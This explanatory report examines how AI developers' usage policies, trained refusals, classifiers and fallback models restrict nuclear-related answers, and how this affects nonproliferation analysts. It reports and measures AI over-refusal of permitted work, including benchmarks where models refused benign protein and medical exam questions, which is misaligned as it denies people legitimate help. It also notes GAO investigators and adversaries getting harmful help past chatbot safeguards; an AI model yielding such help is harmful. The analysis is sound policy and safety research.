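# AI restrictions on nuclear information and the work of arms control, safeguards and nonproliferation analysts

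## Nuclear analysts, their work and how AI models restrict nuclear answers

Companies that develop large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, restrict the help those models give on nuclear weapons so that they don't help a government or group build one. The restrictions also affect people who work against the spread of nuclear weapons: inspectors, government specialists, academics who study how to verify disarmament, and researchers who use public sources to follow nuclear programmes or smuggling. These people work on enrichment plants, reactors, warheads and export-controlled parts, so they ask AI models about the same subjects.

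An analyst at a research institute might be writing a briefing on a country with a declared enrichment plant, meaning one that the government has reported to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear activities. The analyst pastes the plant's size and uranium stock from the agency's latest report into a chatbot and asks how long the plant would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one weapon. Specialists call this the breakout time, and it does not include the time needed to make the weapon itself. Diplomats and legislators quote such estimates when they argue over sanctions or the terms of an agreement.

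An official in that country's weapons programme could type the same sentence to learn how large a stock to build up before expelling the inspectors, or how much warning other governments would get. The wording would not distinguish him from the analyst, and both could take their figures from the same public report. A stated purpose proves little, since anyone can claim to work for a research institute. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes a similar difficulty in telling a scientist with questions about reactors from a spy seeking weapons secrets.

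### Uranium, plutonium and safeguards

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Less than one per cent is uranium-235, the kind whose atoms split readily enough to sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to three to five per cent for most power reactors. Uranium at 20 per cent or above counts as highly enriched, and weapon-grade usually means about 90 per cent. A plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can in principle also enrich it to weapon-grade, which is why civil enrichment plants attract so much attention. Analysts measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU), and a plant's capacity in SWU per year.

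Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons, and it stays in the spent fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. To estimate how much plutonium a country has, analysts therefore start with how powerful its reactors are and how long they have run.

Highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium are the fissile materials that can sustain the chain reaction in a weapon. Obtaining them is the main obstacle for a group without state backing, according to Case Lackner and Kara (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which a weapon cannot be ruled out, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These planning figures allow for losses in manufacture and are not the minimum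 a bomb requires.

Safeguards are the inspections, accounting and monitoring by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A state declares its material, and inspectors compare its records with their own measurements, put seals and cameras on stores, and take samples for analysis. They aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity early enough for other governments to react, so inspection planners routinely have to ask how fast a plant could turn its stock into weapon material, which is the kind of question the analyst put to the chatbot.

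### Five groups of analysts

| Group | What its members produce | Security clearance |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards staff | Inspection findings, checks of material accounts, yearly conclusions about states | None comes with the post; staff take on duties of confidentiality instead |
| Government and national-laboratory specialists | Intelligence assessments, advice to negotiators, detection equipment | Yes, as a rule |
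| Independent open-source analysts | Published estimates, studies of satellite images, databases | Usually none, though some former officials once held one |
| Disarmament verification researchers | Methods and instruments for confirming that a state has dismantled warheads | Mixed: weapons-laboratory staff do, most academics do not |
| Investigators of illicit trade | Reports on front companies, shipments and purchasing networks | Mixed: intelligence officers and some customs officers do; journalists, think-tank researchers and bank compliance staff generally do not |

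A clearance is a government's decision, after a background check, to let a person see its secrets. Each country grants its own clearances, which is awkward for the IAEA because it recruits from its member states and cannot let one of them vet its inspectors. Cleared specialists in a national laboratory can use secret data, in-house computer codes and the help of expert colleagues if a commercial chatbot does not provide an answer. An open-source analyst has fewer alternatives, and no official document to show a company that wants proof of good faith.

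The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) in California employs people from several of these fields. In an outline of its AI work, CNS (2023) described a team under Jeffrey Lewis that follows nuclear developments through commercial satellite images. His colleague Ian Stewart was experimenting with language models to analyse text and open sources, and was also studying trade controls. Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, the centre's scientist in residence, was examining whether agent-based models, which simulate many interacting actors, could contribute to arms control talks and verification. CNS staff were also in discussion with leading technology firms, and that work included red-teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous help out of a model to find where it needs limits. A later CNS primer by Bajema (2024), *Generative AI and WMD Nonproliferation*, lists ways AI could help the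 field, including detecting proliferation and supporting verification, alongside the risk that states or non-state groups use it to develop weapons.

Open-source analysts piece together scattered public information, and nuclear security experts worry about AI doing the same. Case Lackner and Kara drew on two online meetings in 2025 between such experts and AI developers, two groups that had had little contact before. Participants generally saw the primary risk in a model's ability to collect and process large amounts of detailed information quickly, for example by combining satellite images with regulatory filings and environmental statements to work out the layout of a nuclear site. They were concerned about thieves and saboteurs, not states with enrichment plants. Some questioned how much the newest models add, since earlier software could already sift large bodies of data. Still, when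 a researcher uses a model to match satellite images of a suspected plant with public documents, the steps look much like those the participants feared.

### Usage policies

The outermost restriction is the usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with a model. Users see it, if at all, as a web page to accept when opening an account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans using the company's products to design, produce or acquire nuclear weapons, or to develop "weapons-critical technology (such as fissile material production, enrichment, or device design)". The mention of enrichment appears to be recent. ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, holds an excerpt from the May 2026 version in which the corresponding clause covers "nuclear weapons or their precursors" and does not name enrichment.

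OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, cover this more briefly. They prohibit "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE". CBRNE stands for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) does not mention nuclear weapons. Google relies instead on general bans on violence, terrorism and illegal activity, and reserves the right to make exceptions for educational or scientific reasons, among others.

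Read literally, neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's weapons clause covers the analyst in the example, because estimating what an existing plant could produce is not developing enrichment technology, let alone a weapon. If a model or filter blocks the question, that is over-refusal, because the developer's own policy would allow an answer.

Other clauses may matter more to some of the five groups. OpenAI bars uses for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes" unless the company has reviewed and approved them, which could affect a government specialist whose question has nothing to do with building anything. The company also forbids users to aggregate or profile individuals' private or sensitive information without authorisation, which is close to what an investigator does when tracing the directors of a front company. OpenAI may grant specific partners exceptions case by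 case, and Anthropic may write different restrictions into contracts with certain government customers, but a researcher at a small institute has less leverage to negotiate such terms.

### Trained refusal

Developers also train the model itself to decline certain requests. The user then sees an ordinary reply, which may be a short apology or a partial answer that explains what breakout time means and why estimates differ but gives no figure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on that model, evaluates difficult requests mainly by the rate of "safe completion", the share of responses that contain nothing OpenAI's policies disallow. A partial answer can meet that standard. An analyst may find it harder to deal with than a flat refusal, because nothing in it shows where the model withheld information.

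OpenAI flags some users as potentially high risk, and it trained the model to refuse their requests more readily and on a wider range of dual-use topics, which have both peaceful and harmful applications. Two people can therefore get different answers to the same question about an enrichment plant. An analyst who asks about enrichment every day might conceivably be flagged, but outsiders cannot check whether this happens.

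OpenAI has put most of its effort into areas other than nuclear questions. It tested the new model's refusals with a fixed set of hostile prompts covering biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the company builds safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats because nuclear weapons require classified knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment, and because their development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which describes an earlier revision of the company's internal risk rules, listed nuclear and radiological risk among the areas for further research that did not yet meet the criteria for formal tracking. This ranking of dangers is reasonable, but it leaves nuclear analysts with less published information than biologists have about where the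 limits are.

### Classifiers

A classifier is a separate AI system, usually a smaller one, that checks the conversation and labels it as concerning or benign. It can block a request that the main model would have answered. Anthropic has documented its classifiers in more detail than most developers have, although mainly for biology and cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they run on every request to its Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 models. They also check other input, including files, search results and stored memory, so a block can result from words the user never typed. If a classifier for nuclear content works the same way, a single passage in a long inspection report could lead it to block an analyst's request for a summary.

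It is hard to establish whether a nuclear question is likely to trigger a restriction on these models. The help page lists offensive hacking, dual-use biology, attempts to copy the model and some kinds of AI development, but not nuclear topics. However, Anthropic has run a classifier for nuclear conversations, built with the US government, on Claude traffic since 2025. *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, which Anthropic wrote about an earlier model, is more explicit. It describes filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons work. A user who triggered one received an error message. Anthropic aimed these filters at extended, end-to-end weapons work and did not mean them to block educational content or commonly available information. It acknowledged that they sometimes flagged legitimate queries and that even strings of encoded text could trigger them.

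According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request sent through the API, the interface that lets one program send requests to another, returns a normal response with a marker that the model has refused, and usually a category. The named categories include "cyber" and "bio" but none for nuclear topics, so a blocked question about enrichment would presumably be labelled "general_harms", which covers every other area of the usage policy, or have no label. The billing rules give a small clue about how accurate the blocks are. Anthropic charges for requests blocked before any output only in categories where it measures few false alarms, and "general_harms" is not one of them. Nuclear questions are probably a tiny part of that category, so the rule doesn't show how often they are wrongly blocked, but it gives an analyst no reason to assume that a block was justified.

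### Fallback to a weaker model

A developer can pass a flagged request to a less capable model instead of ending the exchange. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* justifies this for biology on the grounds that the substitute, Claude Opus 5, cannot help a malicious user as much. The user sees a notice that the model has changed and a label on the answer. The conversation stays with the weaker model unless the user switches back. That switch may not last, because the original request remains in the conversation and, Anthropic warns, can trigger the same safeguard again.

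Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* distinguishes flagged requests that fall back to another model from those that the system blocks outright. For API users, Anthropic recommends a substitute model in some categories and none in others. Nuclear analysts cannot tell from these pages which outcome to expect. A fallback would do little harm for the breakout question, because a weaker model can easily do the arithmetic. It would do more harm in a long task, such as comparing twenty years of inspection reports in several languages. An institute that runs such a task through the API would also have to switch fallback on, because otherwise its program would receive only the refusal.

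### Human review and account action

The remaining layer of restrictions applies more to the user than to the question. OpenAI lists classifiers, human review and investigations among its monitoring tools, and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes a similar mix of automated systems and human reviewers. Users typically see only the result of a review. At Anthropic, the result can be a warning, slower or more limited service, suspension or account closure. Anthropic says a block is not in itself a sign that the user broke the rules. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, but this total covers violations of every kind and provides no information about nuclear researchers. OpenAI lets users appeal if they think it has made a mistake.

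An account's record can also count in the user's favour. Anthropic mentions "account trust signals" as one way it hopes to block fewer legitimate requests on its Opus models. It also runs two programmes that adjust safeguards for vetted applicants, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, but lists none for nuclear work.

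## Three positions on nuclear restrictions and the analysts they affect

People hold roughly three positions on these restrictions. Some would restrict weapon-related answers for everyone, with government experts advising on the limits. Others think the restrictions protect little and make verification harder. A third group would let the answer depend on who is asking. Few people in the debate have written specifically about nuclear analysts, and several hold parts of more than one position.

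### The case for restricting everyone

Anthropic and officials of the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) hold the first position on nuclear weapons. The NNSA is the Energy Department agency that maintains American warheads and works against the spread of nuclear weapons. Anthropic and the NNSA designed their joint classifier to flag conversations about developing weapons but not those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The label depends on the conversation, though, and Anthropic does not describe treating inspectors or academics differently.

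The argument starts from the size of the harm. A wrongly blocked researcher loses an afternoon or, at worst, a project, whereas help given to a weapons programme could contribute to the destruction of a city, and the company could not take that help back. Anthropic also points out that nuclear conversations are rare, which suggests that a strict limit would inconvenience few people, though analysts probably make up an unusually large share of them.

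A company is also poorly placed to judge which answers are dangerous. The people who know which public detail would save a weapons designer a year of work hold security clearances and cannot explain why. Anthropic concedes that this makes the risk hard for a private firm to assess alone. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous help from Claude in a secure environment, then gave the company a list of warning signs at a classification level its employees could read, without necessarily revealing the secrets behind them. An independent analyst who insists that a question is harmless may well be right, but he too lacks the cleared specialists' knowledge.

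An answer can also be useful to a weapon-maker without containing a secret. OpenAI's 2023 examination of GPT-4 identified a key risk in the model's ability to produce "publicly accessible but difficult-to-find information" and compile it for non-experts. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) quotes the passage in its survey of AI and weapons of mass destruction. *AI “Born Secret”?*, an article from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, recalls that in 1976 an undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information alone, and the government classified his work. Officials evidently thought the assembled design was more sensitive than the published pieces, and a model can do that kind of assembly for anyone who asks.

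Finally, a claimed identity proves little, and there is evidence that hostile users turn to commercial models. *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles* (Trevithick, 2026) draws on a report from Anthropic to describe such users working on missiles with Claude despite its safeguards. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (PBS News, 2026) reports that the company also blocked research that could have led to biological weapons. Neither case is nuclear, but a nuclear weapons programme would have at least as much reason to disguise itself.

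Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, reported that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, the audit body of the US Congress, got further, developing detailed plans for terrorist attacks with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Supporters of the first position can take this as a reason to tighten the limits. Their opponents can reply that the limits evidently stop honest users more reliably than determined ones.

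Anthropic accepts that caution has drawbacks. It gives the example of a system that refuses to help with nuclear engineering coursework, and it admits that its classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about Middle East events that had brought nuclear weapons into the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. Open-source analysts discuss such events as part of their job. The second tool would help them only if the classifier's flag led to a review, since an immediate block would already have interrupted their work.

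### The case that restrictions protect little

The opposing case is that withholding knowledge was never the main barrier to building nuclear weapons, so a chatbot's refusal to explain something adds little protection. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) includes an essay by Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Panda recalls that Manhattan Project scientists understood, even before the first test in July 1945, that no essential secret could stop other countries from building the bomb. The physics was becoming common knowledge, and a determined state could master the complex parts of the design. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have therefore focused on fissile material.

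*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) gives this argument its fullest support. In a year-long study for the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Bajema and Zarka interviewed and surveyed weapons specialists, then discussed the results with experts from government, universities and industry. They concluded that AI may make nuclear weapons work more efficient but does not make the weapons much more accessible. AI cannot produce uranium or plutonium or replace practical experience of handling them. The data that would make a model really useful to a weapon-maker are often scarce or classified. Many of the experts said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably could not act on the answers.

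These are judgements rather than measurements, and they predate the current models. Bajema and Zarka expect the need for hands-on skill to fall if AI matches human knowledge in every field or can work through capable robots. They also found that technically advanced states would gain the most, particularly if they build their own systems on secret data. States that can do this have less need for commercial chatbots, so refusals would probably affect them least.

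Austin Long of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reaches a similar conclusion in another essay for the Federation of American Scientists. He argues that AI could speed up weapon design only with plenty of data on how weapons perform, and that the countries with the longest records of nuclear testing have most of that data. Without such data, he thinks AI is unlikely to change which states acquire the bomb or how fast arsenals develop. He sees China as a possible exception, because it can afford the computing but has carried out fewer tests than the United States or Russia.

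### Khlaaf's objection and the developers' reply

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety. Gault (2025) asked in *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a WIRED article, whether the company's approach would keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon. Khlaaf thinks the promise is "both a magic trick and security theater". According to the AI Now Institute's summary of her objection, a language model's quality depends on its training material, so the classifier is pointless if Claude's training material included no nuclear secrets. If it included none, a good result on the government's tests would not show that the safeguards work, because a model without dangerous knowledge would pass anyway.

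Developers have two answers. The first is that they are preparing for later models. Anthropic says it works with the NNSA because it needs to watch whether its models can supply dangerous technical knowledge as they become more capable. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* why models might gain this ability without anyone intending it. Companies train general-purpose models to be good at mathematics, programming and science because customers pay for those skills, some of which also apply to weapons problems.

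The other answer to Khlaaf's objection is OpenAI's point about public information, which does not depend on secrets in the training data. Her objection is therefore strong against the fear that a model will leak classified designs and weaker against the fear that it will organise published material. Bajema and Zarka's experts mostly agree with her on the separate question of how much such organising helps a group with no uranium or plutonium.

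Open-weight models have public parameters, so people can run them on their own computers. Pan and Cheng, writing in *Arms Control Today* after the success of the Chinese model DeepSeek, argue that nobody can enforce guardrails or detect misuse once a capable model runs on local hardware. A weapon-maker who meets a refusal from Claude can use one of these models instead, and so can an analyst whose institute has the computers and staff to run it. Open-weight models therefore reduce both the security benefit of the restrictions and the harm they do to analysts' work.

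### What verification stands to lose

The second position also rests on the value of people who check governments from outside. Allison and Herzog recall that inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, which came to light in 1991. Later revelations about Iran and about the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan showed that inspectors also needed open-source intelligence. Allison and Herzog also describe "societal verification", in which people outside government monitor nuclear activity through public documents, commercial satellite images and scientific sensors. When a government says that a neighbour is weeks away from a bomb, legislators without an independent estimate have to take its word. It is therefore awkward if the same government helps decide which questions independent analysts may ask an AI model.

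Pan and Cheng describe many uses for AI in this work. The NNSA has used it for years to track foreign nuclear testing and weapons activity, and has been developing tools to find hidden fissile material production and illicit purchasing. Two American national laboratories are developing a model that checks data from reprocessing plants for anomalies, to alert inspectors to possible diversion. The IAEA sees potential in automated review of surveillance footage. Language models could advise exporters on controlled goods, investigate buyers, search transaction records and help customs officers recognise sensitive items from images.

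Most of the tools on this list that are in use or development are specialised systems that governments and laboratories build for themselves, so a refusal by ChatGPT or Claude does not affect them. Refusals matter more for export-control advice and checks on buyers, where Pan and Cheng expect language models to improve on older software, and for small institutes that cannot build their own tools.

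The Federation of American Scientists based its report on a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists, held with the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from advanced technology. The discussion dealt mainly with AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. The federation recommends starting with uses where failures would be easier to manage, including sorting satellite images, detecting anomalies and some kinds of support for verification. It also wants new reviews before any such tool takes on more sensitive functions. Long adds that there are now far more satellite images than people can examine unaided, and that US government analysts already rely on machine learning for the first pass. Independent analysts face the same problem with much smaller staffs.

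Allison and Herzog try to put the contest between hiding and finding into numbers. They give states' ability to conceal a weapons programme a score P and the world's ability to detect one a score D. The difference between the two at time t is their Relative Advantage Index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

They start P at 20 and D at 50, which gives detection a comfortable lead. Concealment then improves along a smooth curve towards a ceiling of 120, because companies keep improving AI and manufacturing tools for commercial reasons. Detection improves in occasional steps, usually after a crisis. The expected number of secret weapons programmes that escape detection over ten years is

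R(10) = ∫₀¹⁰ λ(t) × [1 − Pr(D,t)] dt

Here λ is the rate at which states attempt such programmes, and Pr(D,t) is the chance of detecting one, which falls as the index rises but never below 10 per cent. The paper sets λ at 0.05 a year, which corresponds to ten technically advanced states that each have a 0.5 per cent chance of making an attempt in a given year. It then compares ordinary improvements in detection with a much larger investment that begins in the first year.

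| How fast concealment technology doubles | Undetected programmes in ten years, ordinary detection | Undetected programmes in ten years, large early investment |
|---|---|---|
| Every 36 months | 0.17 | Less than 0.01 |
| Every 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Every 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 |

In the slowest case, detection stays ahead of concealment for about six years even without the extra investment. In the fastest case, it falls behind almost at once and the investment hardly helps. If more states also try because concealment has a clear advantage, the number of undetected programmes in the fastest case rises to 1.44, or 0.90 with the investment. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments should spend early on detection, and that if AI advances very quickly they will get more from export controls, limits on releasing model weights and efforts to reduce states' desire for nuclear weapons.

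The paper presents this as a way of organising the problem, not as a forecast, and the results depend heavily on the scores chosen. Concealment can reach 120, while even the large investment raises detection only to 82, so detection is bound to lose if concealment grows fast enough. The investment also consists largely of sensors, satellites and monitoring systems, and does not include chatbot access for researchers. Still, the paper warns that promising detection tools can sit unused for years because of bureaucracy, secrecy and the need to validate them. A commercial model is one of the few new tools that a small institute can use as soon as it is released, so unnecessary refusals do more harm than they would if official agencies adopted new tools quickly.

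This work supports the second position's premises better than its conclusion. Allison and Herzog want limits on models in the fast case, and Bajema and Zarka recommend stronger safeguards and export controls along with using AI for monitoring. Pan and Cheng would tax developers according to how much their products could contribute to weapons risk, to give them a reason to add safety features or restrict the most dangerous models. The restrictions would remain, but a developer could offset the tax by funding nonproliferation research or building tools for specialists.

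### The case for asking who the user is

The third position starts from the fact that an analyst and a weapons official can ask the breakout question in the same words. If the wording can't distinguish them, a stricter filter will refuse more analysts and a looser one will help more weapons officials. Information about who is asking might distinguish them better. Under trusted access, which gives vetted users a model with fewer restrictions, the developer could let an IAEA inspector get a full answer while an anonymous user gets a cautious one. Supporters can accept both the first group's fears about strangers and the second group's complaint about how restrictions affect analysts.

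No detailed public proposal for such an arrangement appears to exist in the nuclear field. The closest examples are in cybersecurity, and one comes from Anthropic, which treats nuclear questions the same way for all users. In June 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), the company offered a limited model, Fable, to the general public and kept the more capable Mythos for a small number of users. Something similar may be possible for government nuclear specialists. Axios reported in 2025 that Anthropic and the NNSA had spent more than a year looking for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments, where every user would already have a clearance. Deployment in those environments would not help independent analysts.

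Identity checks are one weak point. A developer can check an institute's address and a researcher's publications, but weapons scientists can have genuine university posts, and an honest user can lose a password or share an account. Governments make vetting mistakes too. Panda cites the US Personnel Reliability Program, which vets people who work with nuclear weapons. He considers the principle sound and would extend it to people who operate AI in sensitive military settings, but he acknowledges that the programme has had lapses. A company vetting researchers in dozens of countries would know much less about each of them than a government knows about its own personnel.

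The other weak point is fairness, because the easiest people to vet are those with an employer the company already knows and a passport from a friendly country. Such a test can become crude, as it did in June when the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both models for all customers to comply. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists protested that it was dangerous to take away the best defensive tools without good reason. A similar rule for nuclear work would shut out most of the IAEA's inspectors, who come from its member states.

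Pan and Cheng want any international controls to take account of developing countries' fair access to AI for peaceful purposes. Access to peaceful technology was also part of the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. As Panda explains, states without nuclear weapons agreed to forgo them in return for that access and the nuclear powers' promise to work towards disarmament. Researchers from those states might reasonably object if American companies gave American researchers better tools for judging who was keeping the bargain.

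### Where the positions part

Estimates of how much the restrictions hinder analysts still rest largely on assumption. Supporters of universal restrictions tend to see a blocked question as a delay, while critics see it as weakening public oversight of governments. There is little direct evidence about nuclear analysts, and a list of ways AI could help with verification does not show how often refusals prevent that help.

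Much also depends on whether a classifier can distinguish an analyst's question from a weapon-maker's. If it can, restrictions that apply to everyone would hinder analysts little, and analysts would not need to be vetted. Anthropic is fairly confident in its own classifier, but it acknowledges that its artificial test conversations were clear examples and that real ones are often ambiguous. Analysts' questions about enrichment plants are probably among the ambiguous ones.

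The positions also differ on who should set the limits. Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* argues that leading AI companies can now alter global security faster than governments can regulate them, and that their decisions on releasing models directly affect the risks from weapons of mass destruction. Government guidance would make those decisions better informed, but not necessarily more stable or more open. Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* reported that the Department of Energy began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic in early 2026, after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not published it by September.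 Analysts who think a limit is in the wrong place will find it hard to challenge if the people who set it keep their reasons secret.

The law may decide some cases regardless of what the company prefers. Phillips's student project showed that the US government can classify work that a private person compiled from public sources, and a developer's trust in a user would not change that. Foreign governments and international bodies may not want to rely on a tool that the US government can switch off. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that export controls have worked far worse for software and data than for physical goods, so they may be a poor way to decide which foreigners get access.

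Supporters of universal restrictions would see vetting as a serious failure if it gave even one weapons programme access. A developer could guard against this by admitting only people with American security clearances, but most independent analysts do not have one.

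## How often restrictions stop experts and miss misuse

There is little direct evidence on how often AI models refuse nuclear analysts. Two groups of researchers asked commercial models nuclear questions, but one asked about policy choices and the other about reactors and fusion, so neither tested the tasks of an inspector or a smuggling investigator. The most detailed measurements of over-refusal come from biology. They show how restrictions can go wrong, but a refusal rate for protein design cannot be used to estimate the rate for questions about enrichment plants.

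### Nuclear questions that models answered

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models would advise governments. Its 151 scenarios asked whether a state should threaten or use nuclear weapons, join an arms control agreement, intervene against another country's nuclear programme or seek a bomb of its own. The researchers changed the country and added sentences to turn these into 9,514 prompts, and gave each one to every model five times. Only six of about 380,000 responses were refusals. Five came from GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, and one from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In one, GLM declined to advise Russia on joining a treaty against nuclear tests on the grounds that the matter was too sensitive. Yet GLM recommended a nuclear threat or strike more often than any other model tested.

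Mentioning nuclear weapons therefore seldom triggers a refusal by itself, which helps analysts who work on diplomacy or strategy. However, the prompts were multiple-choice questions that contained no technical analysis, so the models had little to withhold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused none of its 47,570 prompts, even though Anthropic has described filters against nuclear weapons work for that model. The researchers accessed the model through Amazon's cloud service, where the filters may differ.

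*Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (Almeldein, Alnaggar et al., 2025) describes a workshop at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, where fourteen teams spent a day in May 2025 using ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other models on fission and fusion research. The teams recorded no refusals. Their main obstacle was lack of access to restricted data and software. One team found that ChatGPT could not produce usable input files for export-controlled simulation programs, even with manuals and sample files to work from. The team blamed the lack of public material. A user may find it hard to tell such a failure from a refusal, since the answer is vague or incomplete in both cases.

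Another team avoided export-controlled and other sensitive topics. Analysts who do the same will not appear in refusal counts, because they never send the question. A low refusal rate could therefore mean that models are helpful or that careful users are not asking.

### Why a raw refusal rate can mislead

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, measured refusals with 141 requests for help with protein research, arranged in 47 sets of three. Only the target protein changes within each set. The benign version concerns an ordinary human protein, the borderline version a protein from a dangerous organism, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use version a toxin or an organism under the strictest controls. In May 2026 the researchers sent every request to each of 19 models five times, with the same short instruction to act as a helpful research assistant. A panel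 of other AI models classified the responses.

Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.3 to 94.6 per cent for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot. For benign requests alone, the range was zero to 91.5 per cent. Across all models, they refused one in five benign requests and gave only a partial or evasive answer to almost as many.

A high refusal rate might look like a sign of a safe model. To check this, Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups:

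J = share of dual-use requests refused − share of benign requests refused

A model scores 1 if it refuses every dual-use request and no benign ones, and 0 if it refuses all requests or none. The researchers also wrote 15 requests with an openly harmful aim, which any well-designed model should refuse.

| Model | Benign requests refused | Dual-use requests refused | Openly harmful requests refused | J |
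|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.787 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.298 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.132 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.038 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.013 |

Kimi refused the most overall but hardly distinguished between a human protein and a toxin. Grok ranked seventh in overall refusals but first on J. Claude Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use request, so the stricter Opus 4.7 could not improve on that, but it refused benign requests more than twice as often as Opus 4.6.

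A model improves its J by refusing requests from scientists who work on dangerous organisms, because the dual-use requests in the main test still describe legitimate research. An analyst who asks about breakout time is in much the same position. Despite its poor J, Gemini 3.1 Pro might suit that analyst better than Grok, because it refused nearly all the openly harmful requests and only about a sixth of the dual-use ones. However, 64 per cent of its dual-use answers were only partial.

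Refusal rates also varied by type of task. Anthropic's models refused 10 per cent of benign requests about predicting a protein's structure and 84 per cent of those about designing an enzyme. If nuclear restrictions follow the same pattern, they would block questions about improving an existing plant more often than requests to estimate what it can produce. This is only an analogy, and a nuclear classifier may not distinguish between tasks in the same way.

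It is also unclear how much it would help analysts to explain their jobs. Weidener and colleagues tested four other sets of general instructions on five models, using a smaller group of requests. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models and by 27 to 87 points for the other three. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same policy reason, which suggests that they came from a filter with fixed rules rather than from case-by-case decisions by the model. What users say about themselves may have little effect on such a filter.

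### Medical exam questions and a deliberately broad filter

In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) found over-refusal on much more ordinary material. They gave Fable 5, two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 almost 7,000 questions from eight medical and biological test sets, half of them with images. They scored responses against fixed answer keys and counted refusals separately from mistakes.

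Fable 5 refused 17.4 per cent of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 20 per cent of questions about research abstracts and 99.4 per cent of requests to suggest a diagnosis for a rare disease. The other three models refused at most 0.4 per cent of questions on any written test. Most of the refused licensing-exam questions covered basic science, such as anatomy and physiology, which every medical student learns.

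Fable 5, the newest model, looked like the weakest because refusals were counted as errors. It scored 79.7 per cent on the licensing questions, against 94 to 96 per cent for the others, but it was right on 96.6 per cent of those it answered. The questions it refused were not especially hard. All three other models correctly answered 83 per cent of the questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong.

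The refusals were hard to predict or avoid. Fable 5 answered two of three cases of the same illness, Marfan syndrome, and refused the other. When the researchers removed the statement that the model was assisting a specialist physician, it still refused 91 per cent of the rare-disease cases it had refused before. They asked each question only once under each wording, so some individual results might change on a second try, but chance can't explain a refusal rate of 99 per cent.

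Okonkwo and colleagues could not reconcile these results with Anthropic's public description of its biology filter as covering work that could help with weapons. Anthropic has since explained that it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5 in June, because refining the filter first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. On 7 August it introduced a narrower classifier. Staff had rewritten the rules for permitted and restricted content, with advice from internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's own tests, the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent across its products.

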